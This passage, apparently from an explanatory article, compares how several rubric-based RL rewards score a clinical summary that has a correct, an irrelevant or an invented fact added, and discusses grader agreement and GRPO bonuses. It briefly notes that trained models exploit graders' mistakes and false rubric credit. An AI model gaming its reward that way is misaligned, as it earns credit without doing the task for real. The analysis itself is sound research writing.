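The table shows these rewards for a summary with four of Mr Miller's five facts, one per sentence, and for the same summary with one sentence added. The calculations assume equal weights and a perfect grader, and leave out CuRe's separate length penalty. The record mentions the shirt but not the spray.

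| Reward | Four listed facts | Plus relief at rest | Plus blue shirt | Plus invented spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FORK | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CuRe | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PaperCritic | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

None of the four rewards gives the model credit for adding the relief at rest. FORK treats it like padding, which may do little harm with long rubrics but suits a checklist of five facts poorly. CuRe's half credit is in effect a reduced penalty, because a claim worth half a point lowers the average of a summary whose other claims are all worth one. This may explain why the trained captioner, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, became more selective. On the DREAM-1K benchmark, its precision rose from 33% to 48%, while its recall fell from 38% to 36%. An earlier stage of training on example captions also contributed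 to these changes.

Only PaperCritic's reward distinguishes the relief from the shirt. It can favour adding the relief if the summary also contains a bad sentence, because a good sentence then raises the average. But the reward depends on a grader's judgment of what matters. GPT-5.4's labels for whether a point was sound and substantive correlated with human experts' labels at 0.62, about as well as the experts' labels correlated with one another's (0.60). A model trained on such judgments could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes about importance, just as models exploit false credit on listed criteria.

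A small capped bonus for extra facts would directly reward including the relief at rest, but its effect would probably fade. Once the model adds enough extra facts to reach the cap in every summary, all the summaries in a group receive the same bonus, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average reward. The bonus would then no longer encourage padding, but it also wouldn't favor the relief at rest over a less useful fact that earns the same bonus.
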